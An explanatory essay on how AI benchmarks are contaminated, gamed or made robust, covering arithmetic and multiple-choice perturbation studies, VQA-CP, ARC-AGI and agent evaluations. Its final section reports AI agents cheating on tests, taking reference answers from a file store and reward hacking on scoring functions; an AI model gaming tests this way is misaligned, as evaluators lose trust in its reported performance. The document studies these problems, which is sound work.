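Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Tickets cost 8 dollars each and Sam buys 5. How much does he pay?" The answer is 40 dollars. The table shows five ways to alter the question.

| Alteration | Altered question | Answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Sam buys five tickets at 8 dollars apiece. What does he pay in total?" | 40 | The same, if the new wording is as clear |
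| Typing errors | "Tickest cost 8 dolars each and Sam buy s 5. How much does he pya?" | 40 | Harder to read, for people too |
| Changed numbers | "Tickets cost 9 dollars each and Sam buys 7. How much does he pay?" | 63 | About the same, unless the arithmetic gets harder |
| Irrelevant fact | "Tickets cost 8 dollars each and Sam buys 5, two of them in the back row. How much does he pay?" | 40 | Harder, because the solver has to decide whether the row matters |
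| Changed logic | "Tickets cost 8 dollars each, but every fifth one is free. Sam takes 5. How much does he pay?" | 32 | Harder, because there is an extra step |

A paraphrase is the fairest of these tests, but a model that has memorised the original question may still give the memorised answer. Changing the numbers detects this because the memorised answer is now wrong. Changing the logic can also detect a memorised method, but a lower score is then harder to interpret, because even a solver who understands the problem will make more mistakes if the change adds steps.

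### GSM-Symbolic and the role of chance

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is an early and widely discussed test of this kind. It turns 100 questions from GSM8k, the school arithmetic benchmark, into templates with variables for names and numbers, and conditions such as that the answer must be a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

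Scores on the new versions were generally lower than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers, and adding conditions to a question lowered them more. In a separate test, adding a statement that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data.

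The researchers were struck by how much each model's score varied across the 50 tests. The gap between the best and the worst was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or four points, and the best of 50 such scores will typically beat the worst by about 18. The variation does show that the models weren't simply failing the same templates every time, because then their scores would have been constant. It doesn't show that they were matching patterns, since a pupil who understands arithmetic but makes careless slips would produce the same variation.

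The drop in scores from the original questions is harder to attribute to chance. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the middle of the model's 50 new scores. If the models' results were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. They aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 questions, and slightly easier numbers in the original versions would have helped every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic, but they also suspected contamination. Results on GSM1k, the set of newly written problems, give some support to that suspicion. Phi-3 models lost points on both tests, while GPT-4o lost almost nothing on either.

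The fall of up to 65% is too large to be luck, but the altered questions test more than arithmetic. School problems normally mention only facts that matter, so a reader told that tickets are in the back row might reasonably wonder whether they are cheaper. Working out how much of the fall reflects a weakness specific to language models would require people's scores on the same questions. The newest models in the study were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, so its general conclusion applies to the systems of 2024.

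### Rewording six benchmarks

Paraphrases avoid most of these complications. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and the answer options stayed the same. The questions came from MMLU, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, the reading test RACE and three science tests (ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ). The best model, Mistral Large, averaged 87% on the original wording, while several did no better than guessing.

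On average, the models gave inconsistent answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions across the six versions. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower with the paraphrases, five scored about the same and one scored higher. But a fall of well under one point can put a model in the first group. The researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures of the six versions and counted a model as scoring about the same if its original score lay within the middle half of the resulting scores. Those scores lie close together because the test has about 14,000 questions.

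The paper shows the drops in accuracy only in a chart, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and last paraphrases. On the original wording, it was 59% if every benchmark counts equally, or 55% if every question does. The average drop was therefore about five points or about one, depending on how the researchers averaged.

Paraphrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the models. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 for all six benchmarks, so more than 95% of the pairs of models kept their order if there were no ties. Accuracy ranged from chance level to 87%, and most pairs were too far apart for a change of a few points to reorder them. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the order would hold for top models with similar scores. Lunardi and colleagues also suspected that models had memorised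 the older benchmarks, because more models tended to lose accuracy on those, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not significant with only six benchmarks.

Some of the falls may come from bad paraphrases. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning but avoid negations, which is difficult if the question asks which option is not true. They argue that the paraphrases must be sound because the models' answers became more varied as the researchers added more versions of a question. But the number of different answers to a question cannot fall when a version is added, even a nonsensical one. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases need further checks, including by people.

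### A statistical test for overfitting

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, turned the same comparison into a formal test called C-BOD, short for Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector. By overfitting they mean reliance on the particular wording of a benchmark. Another language model rewords every question and leaves the answer options alone. The evaluator then counts two kinds of question: those the tested model gets right only in the original wording ($b$), and those it gets right only in the new wording ($c$). If the wording makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures how far apart they are:

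$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

C-BOD flags a model if $b$ is larger than $c$ and $\chi^2$ is above about 3.84, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. On a large benchmark, even a very small drop in accuracy can meet this test. Suppose a model's result changes on 1,000 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, with 540 lost and 460 gained. Then $\chi^2$ is $80^2/1000 = 6.4$, and C-BOD flags the model although its accuracy has fallen by less than 0.6 points.

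C-BOD used Claude 3.5 Haiku to reword MMLU questions and flagged 22 of the 27 open models and all five GPT models tested. The open models lost an average of 2.15% of their correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 75.0% to 72.4% and GPT-5-mini's from 90.6% to 88.4%, but the ranking of the five GPT models did not change.

McNemar's test can show that the new wording lowers the score, but not why. Before attributing the drop to overfitting, an evaluator has to know that the new questions are as clear as the originals. Cohen-Inger and colleagues took more care over this than most. They had a reasoning model check every rewording, corrected the 1% to 2% with errors of meaning, and had people review about a fifth of the MMLU questions. Even so, one of the paper's examples of overfitting is a faulty question. In the original, 7 divided by the reciprocal of an integer equals 4, but in the new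 version, 7 divided by the integer itself equals 4. The rewording changed the equation, and neither version, as printed, has an integer solution.

Among the open models, the larger and more accurate ones tended to lose more, which the researchers see as a sign that high scorers depend more on familiar phrasing. A simpler explanation for at least part of the trend is that the smallest Llama model had almost nothing to lose. It scored 28%, where guessing gives 25%, and rewording a question doesn't change how often guesses are right. Among the GPT models, however, the most accurate one lost the smallest share of its correct answers.

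C-BOD and the study of six benchmarks also do not remove a common source of spurious bias. Models can often pick the right option without seeing the question, and the clues they use are still there when the question is paraphrased but the options stay the same.

### Typing errors, stray marks and rankings

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of alterations on more recent models. Some introduced typing errors, deleted small words, or split or merged words. Others put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the question, or added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal. GPT-4o also wrote paraphrases. For the riskiest alterations, a language model judged whether the question still contained what was needed to reach the same answer, and found that it did in 99.8% of 2,400 cases.

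The table shows results for five of the eight models, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each fall is in percentage points and is for the alteration in its group that lowered scores the most.

| Model | Original accuracy | Errors in words and spacing | Marks around the question | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
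| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Figures for the worst alteration overstate the loss a typical user would see. Claude lost an average of 3.2 points across all six alterations to words and spacing. The test for typing errors was also severe, because each word had a 50% chance of being mistyped. Paraphrases lowered scores only slightly for every model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that the effect may be small because a language model wrote the paraphrases, and its wording may be plainer than a person's or suit other models better.

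Some of the largest drops in score probably have little to do with ability. Putting quotation marks around the question cut Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11% when the prompt began with a few worked examples. Random guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to answer in the format the scoring program required. On HumanEval, a programming test, altering words cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model copied the broken words into its code, which then didn't run.

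To see whether the alterations changed the ranking, Romanou and colleagues compared the order of the six open models before and after each one. A single alteration changed the order in 63% of cases. The average rank correlation was between about 0.80 and 0.97 for nearly every type of alteration, but only 0.63 to 0.74 for added line breaks and quotation marks. With six models, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)}$$

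where $d$ is the number of places each model moves. If two neighbours swap, $\rho$ is 0.94, and if all three pairs of neighbours swap, it is 0.83. Most alterations therefore did about as much damage to the ranking as one to three such swaps.

This is compatible with the stable rankings that Lunardi and colleagues found. They used only paraphrases, which are among the milder alterations in Brittlebench, and a single swap in rank hardly affects a correlation over 34 models. Anyone choosing between two models should still be wary of a difference of a point or two, because a stray line break could reverse it.

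Even changing one character in a prompt can shift a model's score a lot. Benchmarks often show a model some worked examples before the question, and *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests 30 different characters as the separator between those examples. The choice moved the MMLU scores of three small open models by 18 to 29 points, and the right character could put any of the three first. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% but ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@" sign. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores, so a range between the best and worst case can reflect one odd character more than the other 29.

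### Scores that demand consistency

An average score doesn't reveal whether a model fails the same questions each time. Suppose there are three versions of each of 100 questions, and a model scores 90% on each version. If it fails the same ten questions every time, it solves 90 questions in all three versions. If it fails ten different questions each time, it solves only 70 in all three. And if its failures are random, the number will be about 73, because $0.9^3$ is 0.729. In general, with $k$ versions and an accuracy of $a$ on each, the share $S$ of questions that the model solves in every version must satisfy

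$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - k(1 - a)\right) \;\leq\; S \;\leq\; a$$

A strict consistency score reports $S$, which counts a question only if the model solves all its versions. This suits a user who needs a correct answer whichever version of the question they ask. But the score tends to fall as the evaluator adds versions. A model that failed at random on 10% of versions would score 59% with five versions per question and 8% with 24. Two strict scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same alterations. Faulty versions also distort a strict score more than an average. If 1.5% of rewordings changed the meaning, about 7% of questions with five rewordings would have at least one faulty version.

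Romanou and colleagues measure inconsistency in a different way. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that a model solves, and let a bar mean the average over all questions. The total variance of right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

$$\bar{p}\,(1 - \bar{p}) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \overline{p_i (1 - p_i)}$$

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from models answering the same question correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. The brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total. Both example models are 90% accurate, but the one that always fails the same ten questions has a brittleness of 0%, while the one that fails ten different questions each time has a brittleness of 74%. The brittleness measured in real models was roughly half for most of the open ones and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

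The model with a brittleness of 74% still solves 70 of the 100 questions in every version, so the percentage is not the share of its answers that depend on the wording. The researchers ran each version only once, so their figures also include any variation that would come from asking the identical question twice.

Other scores measure only whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are right. A model that always chooses the first option, for example, is perfectly consistent. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (0.79). *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) plots both consistency and accuracy for each question, averaged over 16 models. Questions that the models answer consistently and correctly no longer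 help to tell them apart. Where the models are consistently wrong, the paper suggests that they may share a misconception, possibly from training.

### Whether robustness comes with mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that most robustness studies use difficult benchmarks, where models are still unreliable, which leads researchers to conclude wrongly that the models are brittle in general. If a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, inconsistency on hard tasks will disappear as models improve, and there is less need to measure robustness separately.

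One study tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, which ranged from IMDb's film reviews to GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Each item appeared in 24 settings with different wording, worked examples, stray characters or levels of randomness in the model's output. Robustness was the share of items to which a model gave the same answer in all 24 settings. Across all models and datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDb, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, robustness was between 81% and 94%. If the mistakes had been random, it would have been between 33% and 54%.

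Random mistakes are a weak baseline, though. Some reviews are ambiguous or mislabeled, and a model will tend to disagree with their labels in every setting, which raises its robustness above the random figure. The 92.4% also depends on pooling very easy and very hard datasets. Within one dataset, models with similar performance could differ widely in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but their robustness was 78% and 56%.

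Brittlebench gives the thesis mixed support. Adding marks around the question lowered the weakest model's score by far the most and affected Claude and GPT-5 very little. But errors in words and spacing lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and Llama 3.1-8B's by only 9.4, although their original scores were 38 points apart. Su and colleagues found that the choice of separator changed Llama-3.1-70B's score on a common-sense test by 40 points, compared with 29 for the 8B version, even though the larger model did better overall.

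Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could reply that none of these models had mastered the tasks. Their claim is about tasks like IMDb, so results on MMLU or GPQA can't refute it. The closest thing to a fair test is in Brittlebench, where Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 92.0% to 89.2% after typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces. Its error rate rose by about a third, from 8.0% to 10.8%. When the model reasoned step by step, the drop was slightly smaller, from 93.0% to 90.6%. On IMDb, the least robust model changed its answer in at least one setting for 19% of the reviews. The claim seems right as a broad trend across tasks, but a high score on one wording doesn't make it safe to skip testing others.

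This kind of robustness is also narrower than generalisation. The one-word film-review classifier, which checks only for "not", would give the same answer in nearly all of the 24 settings, because extra spaces, new examples and changes in randomness don't remove that word. It would count as highly robust but still misclassify reviews from the magazine with the understated critics.

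## What happens when an out-of-distribution test becomes a target

Premise 4 is that a score favouring unfamiliar items will force developers to build models that generalise. Goodhart's law suggests that it may not. A measure is useful as long as it rises and falls with the quality people care about. Once people are rewarded for raising the measure, they look for the easiest way to do it, which may not improve that quality and may even make it worse.

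This could easily happen with the film reviews. Suppose the company makes an OOD test from the 100 reviews on which the "not" rule fails, to penalize classifiers that rely on that word. A developer who knows how the company built the test can reverse the rule, so that "not" marks a good review and its absence a bad one. The reversed classifier gets all 100 right, but it gets the other 900 of the original 1,000 wrong and relies on the word as much as before.

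In 2020 Teney et al. reported that researchers had been doing something close to this on a widely used OOD benchmark.

### Questions about pictures, with the answers rearranged

The benchmark was VQA-CP, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Its questions come from an older collection, VQA v2, where a model can often guess the answer from the first few words of the question. For example, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" is "yes".

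VQA-CP ("changing priors") was designed to penalise models that guess in this way. Its questions were sorted into 65 types by their opening words, and questions of the same type with the same answer were grouped. The groups were then assigned at random to the training set or the test set, while making sure that most words in the test questions also appeared in training. As a result, answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A model that has learned to answer "yes" after a certain opening will do badly if the answer in the test is usually "no".

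VQA-CP became the standard out-of-distribution benchmark in its field, and scores rose steadily. Teney et al. found three faults in how researchers were using it.

Most of the published methods exploited how the designers had split the data. Since the common training answers are rare in the test, anything that makes a model less likely to give those answers will raise its score, whether or not the model makes better use of the picture. Some methods used the opening words of the questions directly, and one used the question types from which the designers had made the split.

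Many researchers also tuned their models on the test set. Developers normally use a separate validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, but VQA-CP didn't have one, and a random sample of the training questions wouldn't show how well a model performs under the shift. Tuning on an OOD test is worse than tuning on an IID test, because the settings that suit the shifted data may be very different from those that suit the training data. It also defeats the purpose of an OOD test, which is to simulate data that the developer knows nothing about.

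The usual check on ordinary data did not reveal the damage. To show that their methods still worked on such data, researchers retrained the model on VQA v2 before testing it there, so the model that passed was not the one with the high OOD score. VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers. This makes "yes" and "no" about equally common, so a method that reverses the answer patterns in its training data has little to reverse.

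### Random answers that beat trained models

To show how much these practices could add to a score, Teney et al. built several methods that were useless by design. One of them ignores the picture and reads only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer $k$ goes with each question type $t$ in the training data, and then picks an answer at random with probabilities that reverse those counts:

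$$P(k \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{H_{t,k}}$$

Here $H_{t,k}$ is the count. The method leaves out answers that are very rare in training. Suppose that 90 of 100 training questions with a certain opening have the answer "yes" and 10 have "no". The method will answer "no" 90% of the time. If the test reverses the training proportions, the method will be right on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%, of the questions. A method that guessed in the training proportions would be right on 18%.

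The table shows accuracy in percent. The second column is for 8,000 questions that Teney et al. held out from the training data, and the remaining columns are for the OOD test. "Other" questions are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Method | Held-out training questions | OOD test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training proportions | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
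| Random, reversed proportions | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary trained network | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| The same, top answer struck out | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, trained with a penalty | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

The reversed guesses beat every published method on yes/no questions, where the best had reached 72.8%, and on number questions, where the best had reached 31.1%. They were almost never right on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for a guess to be right by luck.

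Using the network's second-ranked answer instead of its top-ranked one nearly doubled its accuracy on yes/no questions but more than halved its accuracy on the held-out training questions.

The penalty in the last row resembles the published methods most closely. Teney et al. trained the network on extra copies of the questions paired with the wrong pictures, and penalised it for answering these correctly. They deliberately followed the faulty practice of choosing the penalty's strength by the test score. The network scored 55.4%, above the best published score of 52.0%, but its accuracy on the held-out questions fell by more than ten points. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have hidden most of this loss, since the network scored 57.2% there with the penalty and 59.9% without it.

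A team could have gone further by using the reversed guesses for yes/no and number questions and the best published method for the rest. Teney et al. point out that a simple classifier can sort questions into these three types with over 99% accuracy. Based on the paper's figures, the combined method would score about 58%, even though it would ignore the picture on about 44% of the questions.

Some of the progress was real. On the other questions, which are much harder to game, a milder penalty raised the network's OOD accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered its accuracy on held-out questions by 2.3 points. A method called Unshuffling gained 4.7 points OOD and lost only 0.8 on held-out questions. However, it did best on VQA-CP when it used the question openings, which again relies on knowing how the designers made the split.

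Premise 4 is therefore only partly correct. A leaderboard does put pressure on developers, but that pressure doesn't have to lead to generalisation. The WOOD Score is less vulnerable to this trick, because the answers aren't known to reverse on reviews that differ from the training data. But anyone who has the training and test reviews can work out, without any labels, which test reviews carry the most weight, and tune a model to them.

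### Puzzles that nobody can prepare for

Benchmark designers can try to prevent such tricks by making every task different. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 with this aim. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes its format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented example, every first grid contains an outline and every second grid contains the same outline filled with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

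People wrote every task, and each has its own rule. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist. Two people who tried the private tasks of the original version scored 97% and 98%. At least two ordinary people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the third version, people take about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and five minutes for one in the second.

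ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, also keeps the test tasks unpublished. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks for final competition scores and 120 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so they could leak.

These precautions made the benchmark last. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original private tasks by trying huge numbers of small programs, and the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, scores fell to near zero. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* gives 0.0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the end of the year, ARC Prize had confirmed 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro running inside a program from the company Poetiq that makes the model revise its answers.

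### Practice at the format

Chollet and colleagues believe that some of this rise came from a new kind of overfitting. The hidden tasks have different rules from the public ones, but they come from the same distribution. A developer can have a model invent and solve more tasks in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, few of the hidden ones will be very different from those the model has trained on. The model is then tested on new tasks of a familiar kind, just as CLIP was tested on sketches after training on many others.

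Their main evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, without mentioning the benchmark or saying which number stands for which colour. Yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It must have learned these pairings from ARC material.

This shows that the model was familiar with the benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the model had seen the hidden tasks, because the colour code is public. It also doesn't show how much that familiarity helped. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect or tell whether the companies intended it. They also think reasoning models have made real progress, because a model that can only recall its training data could not have adapted to these tasks.

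### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to learn by trial and error what the keys do and how to win. Later levels add complications.

The score measures how quickly the player learns. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

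$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count more than earlier ones, and the total is an average over all games. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

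When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes the game to the model and sends back the model's moves.

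OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. After each move, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model had to work out the game almost from scratch on every turn. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

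ARC Prize now reports results under both conditions. Its Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and carries forward only the notes a model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its maker's features for managing memory. The table gives Astra's percentage scores on the semi-private games by the amount of reasoning ARC Prize allowed, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

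| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

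Changing the harness is different from the trick of reversing the answers in VQA-CP, because the two settings contain no information about the games and customers who use OpenAI's products get them too. The higher score is probably the better guide to how Astra will perform in practice. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with those conditions.

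Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a large improvement in a few weeks, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

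### Whether the models learned to generalise

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% score as proof that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. With the Standard harness, it wrote notes that reduced unfamiliar games to compact lists of objects, rules and planned moves. It is hard to see how a model could do this by recalling answers.

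The design of the benchmark also rules out the simplest explanations. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and designed the two sets to have little overlap in how they work. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The designers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

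ARC Prize had also seen that preparation for particular games can carry over poorly to others. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game. Astra did well across the whole semi-private set, so it can't have relied on a few game-specific tricks like these.

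But a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, much as developers may have done with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize wants its official ranking to discount such preparation. It can refuse to use a harness with built-in strategies, but it can't inspect the training data of a model it reaches through a company's servers. Astra was also tested on semi-private games, which ARC Prize had been sending to those servers since the launch. ARC Prize considers the risk of a leak small. A result on the 55 fully private games would reduce the doubt, though it wouldn't settle whether Astra had practised on similar ones.

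A model can also both generalise better and benefit from practice at the format. If it trains on many invented games and then masters new ones with different rules, it has generalised from some games to others, but it remains uncertain whether the skill extends beyond games of this kind. ARC Prize says that Astra isn't a general AI, and points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize isn't wholly detached, since it has received sponsorship from five AI companies, but it has appointed an independent academic panel to audit its testing.

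Models had made great progress on ARC-AGI-2 by late 2025, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-3 a few months later was half a percent. If the earlier progress had been fully general, more of it should have carried over. It is unclear how much more, because the new test required different skills, its scoring squared the efficiency of each level, and, as OpenAI showed, its harness made models lose what they had worked out.

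### Ways to protect a test

Hiding the test items is the most familiar defence, and it works against memorised answers. It would not have stopped the random guesses on VQA-CP, which relied only on knowing how the designers had split the data. It also didn't stop developers from practising for ARC-AGI-2, because the public and hidden tasks were so alike. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that hidden test items need to be out of distribution relative to anything the designers publish. However, hiding the items also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty ones, such as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

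Designers can also keep replacing the items. New items of the same kind, like the arithmetic problems in GSM1k, can reveal that a model has memorised the old ones. But a model that has practised the format will do well on them too, and only a new kind of task will reveal that. Such tasks are expensive to make. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio, wrote its own game engine and had ten people try every game. Scores on a new version also can't be compared with earlier ones, so nobody can say whether 54% on ARC-AGI-2 is a greater achievement than 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

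Teney et al. recommend testing models on several kinds and degrees of shift. The reversed film-review classifier scores 100% on the reviews where the "not" rule fails, but it would do very badly on a test where the rule holds and gain nothing on one where "not" is equally common in good and bad reviews. A developer therefore can't do well on all three tests by reversing the rule. Teney et al. also suggest slightly altering questions or pictures to check that the model's answer changes when it should, and reporting results side by side, because a single number may hide where a method does worse. This advice conflicts with premise 4, which relies on a single headline score to push developers in the right direction.

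An easier defence is to report an in-distribution score from the same trained model. Researchers using VQA-CP could do this by setting aside 8,000 training questions, which would have exposed the random guesses. Readers would also have seen that the penalised network gained 16.6 points on the OOD test but lost 10.5 on familiar questions. Teney et al. add that researchers should tune the baselines as carefully as their own methods and repeat small gains with different random seeds. They also warn of leaks that matter only on an OOD test. Some methods for VQA-CP had used records of where people look in the pictures. These records existed for only some of the training questions, whose answers happened to be distributed more like the test answers.

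This defence works less well for large language models, because outsiders don't know the training data and so can't hold out part of it. Even if they could, holding out data would only detect methods that do better on unfamiliar data by doing worse on familiar data, as on VQA-CP. A company could add a million practice games to a model's training without making the model worse at anything else.

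## Counting cheating as failure in tests of AI agents

A film-review classifier can only return labels, but an AI agent works through a task in many steps and has tools, for example to run code, edit files or search the web. Suppose the film-review company asks an agent to repair a fault in its sorting program, and hidden tests decide whether the repair works. The agent may find and fix the fault. If the company has set up the test carelessly, the agent may instead find someone else's solution or interfere with the scoring, and so pass without solving the task itself.

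Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which an agent obtains information that reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

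Solution contamination happens during the test, whereas training-data contamination and learned shortcuts arise during training. An agent that cheats may have learned nothing about the task beforehand. Reviewers can read a record of the agent's actions, but evaluators usually have to infer shortcuts and memorised answers from patterns in the scores.

Unfamiliar tasks don't prevent cheating. During development tests of *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark about collaborative software projects, agents had access to a private file store that also held the reference answers. In a few cases, an agent took them. Those agents would have passed even if the questions had been unlike anything in their training data.

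A test's design may matter more than how familiar it is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and over 43 times as often on another. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection, though those tasks may also have been harder.

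### Three rules for the same ten runs

Suppose the agent attempts ten repairs. It solves five, passes three by cheating and fails two without cheating. The company can score the three cheated passes in different ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Drop them | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Count them as failures | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Each rule amounts to a guess about what the agent would have done if it hadn't cheated. Let $n$ be the number of runs, $s$ the number solved, $c$ the number of cheated passes, and $q$ the share of those $c$ tasks that the agent could have solved honestly. Its score for honest work would then be

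$$\frac{s + q\,c}{n}$$

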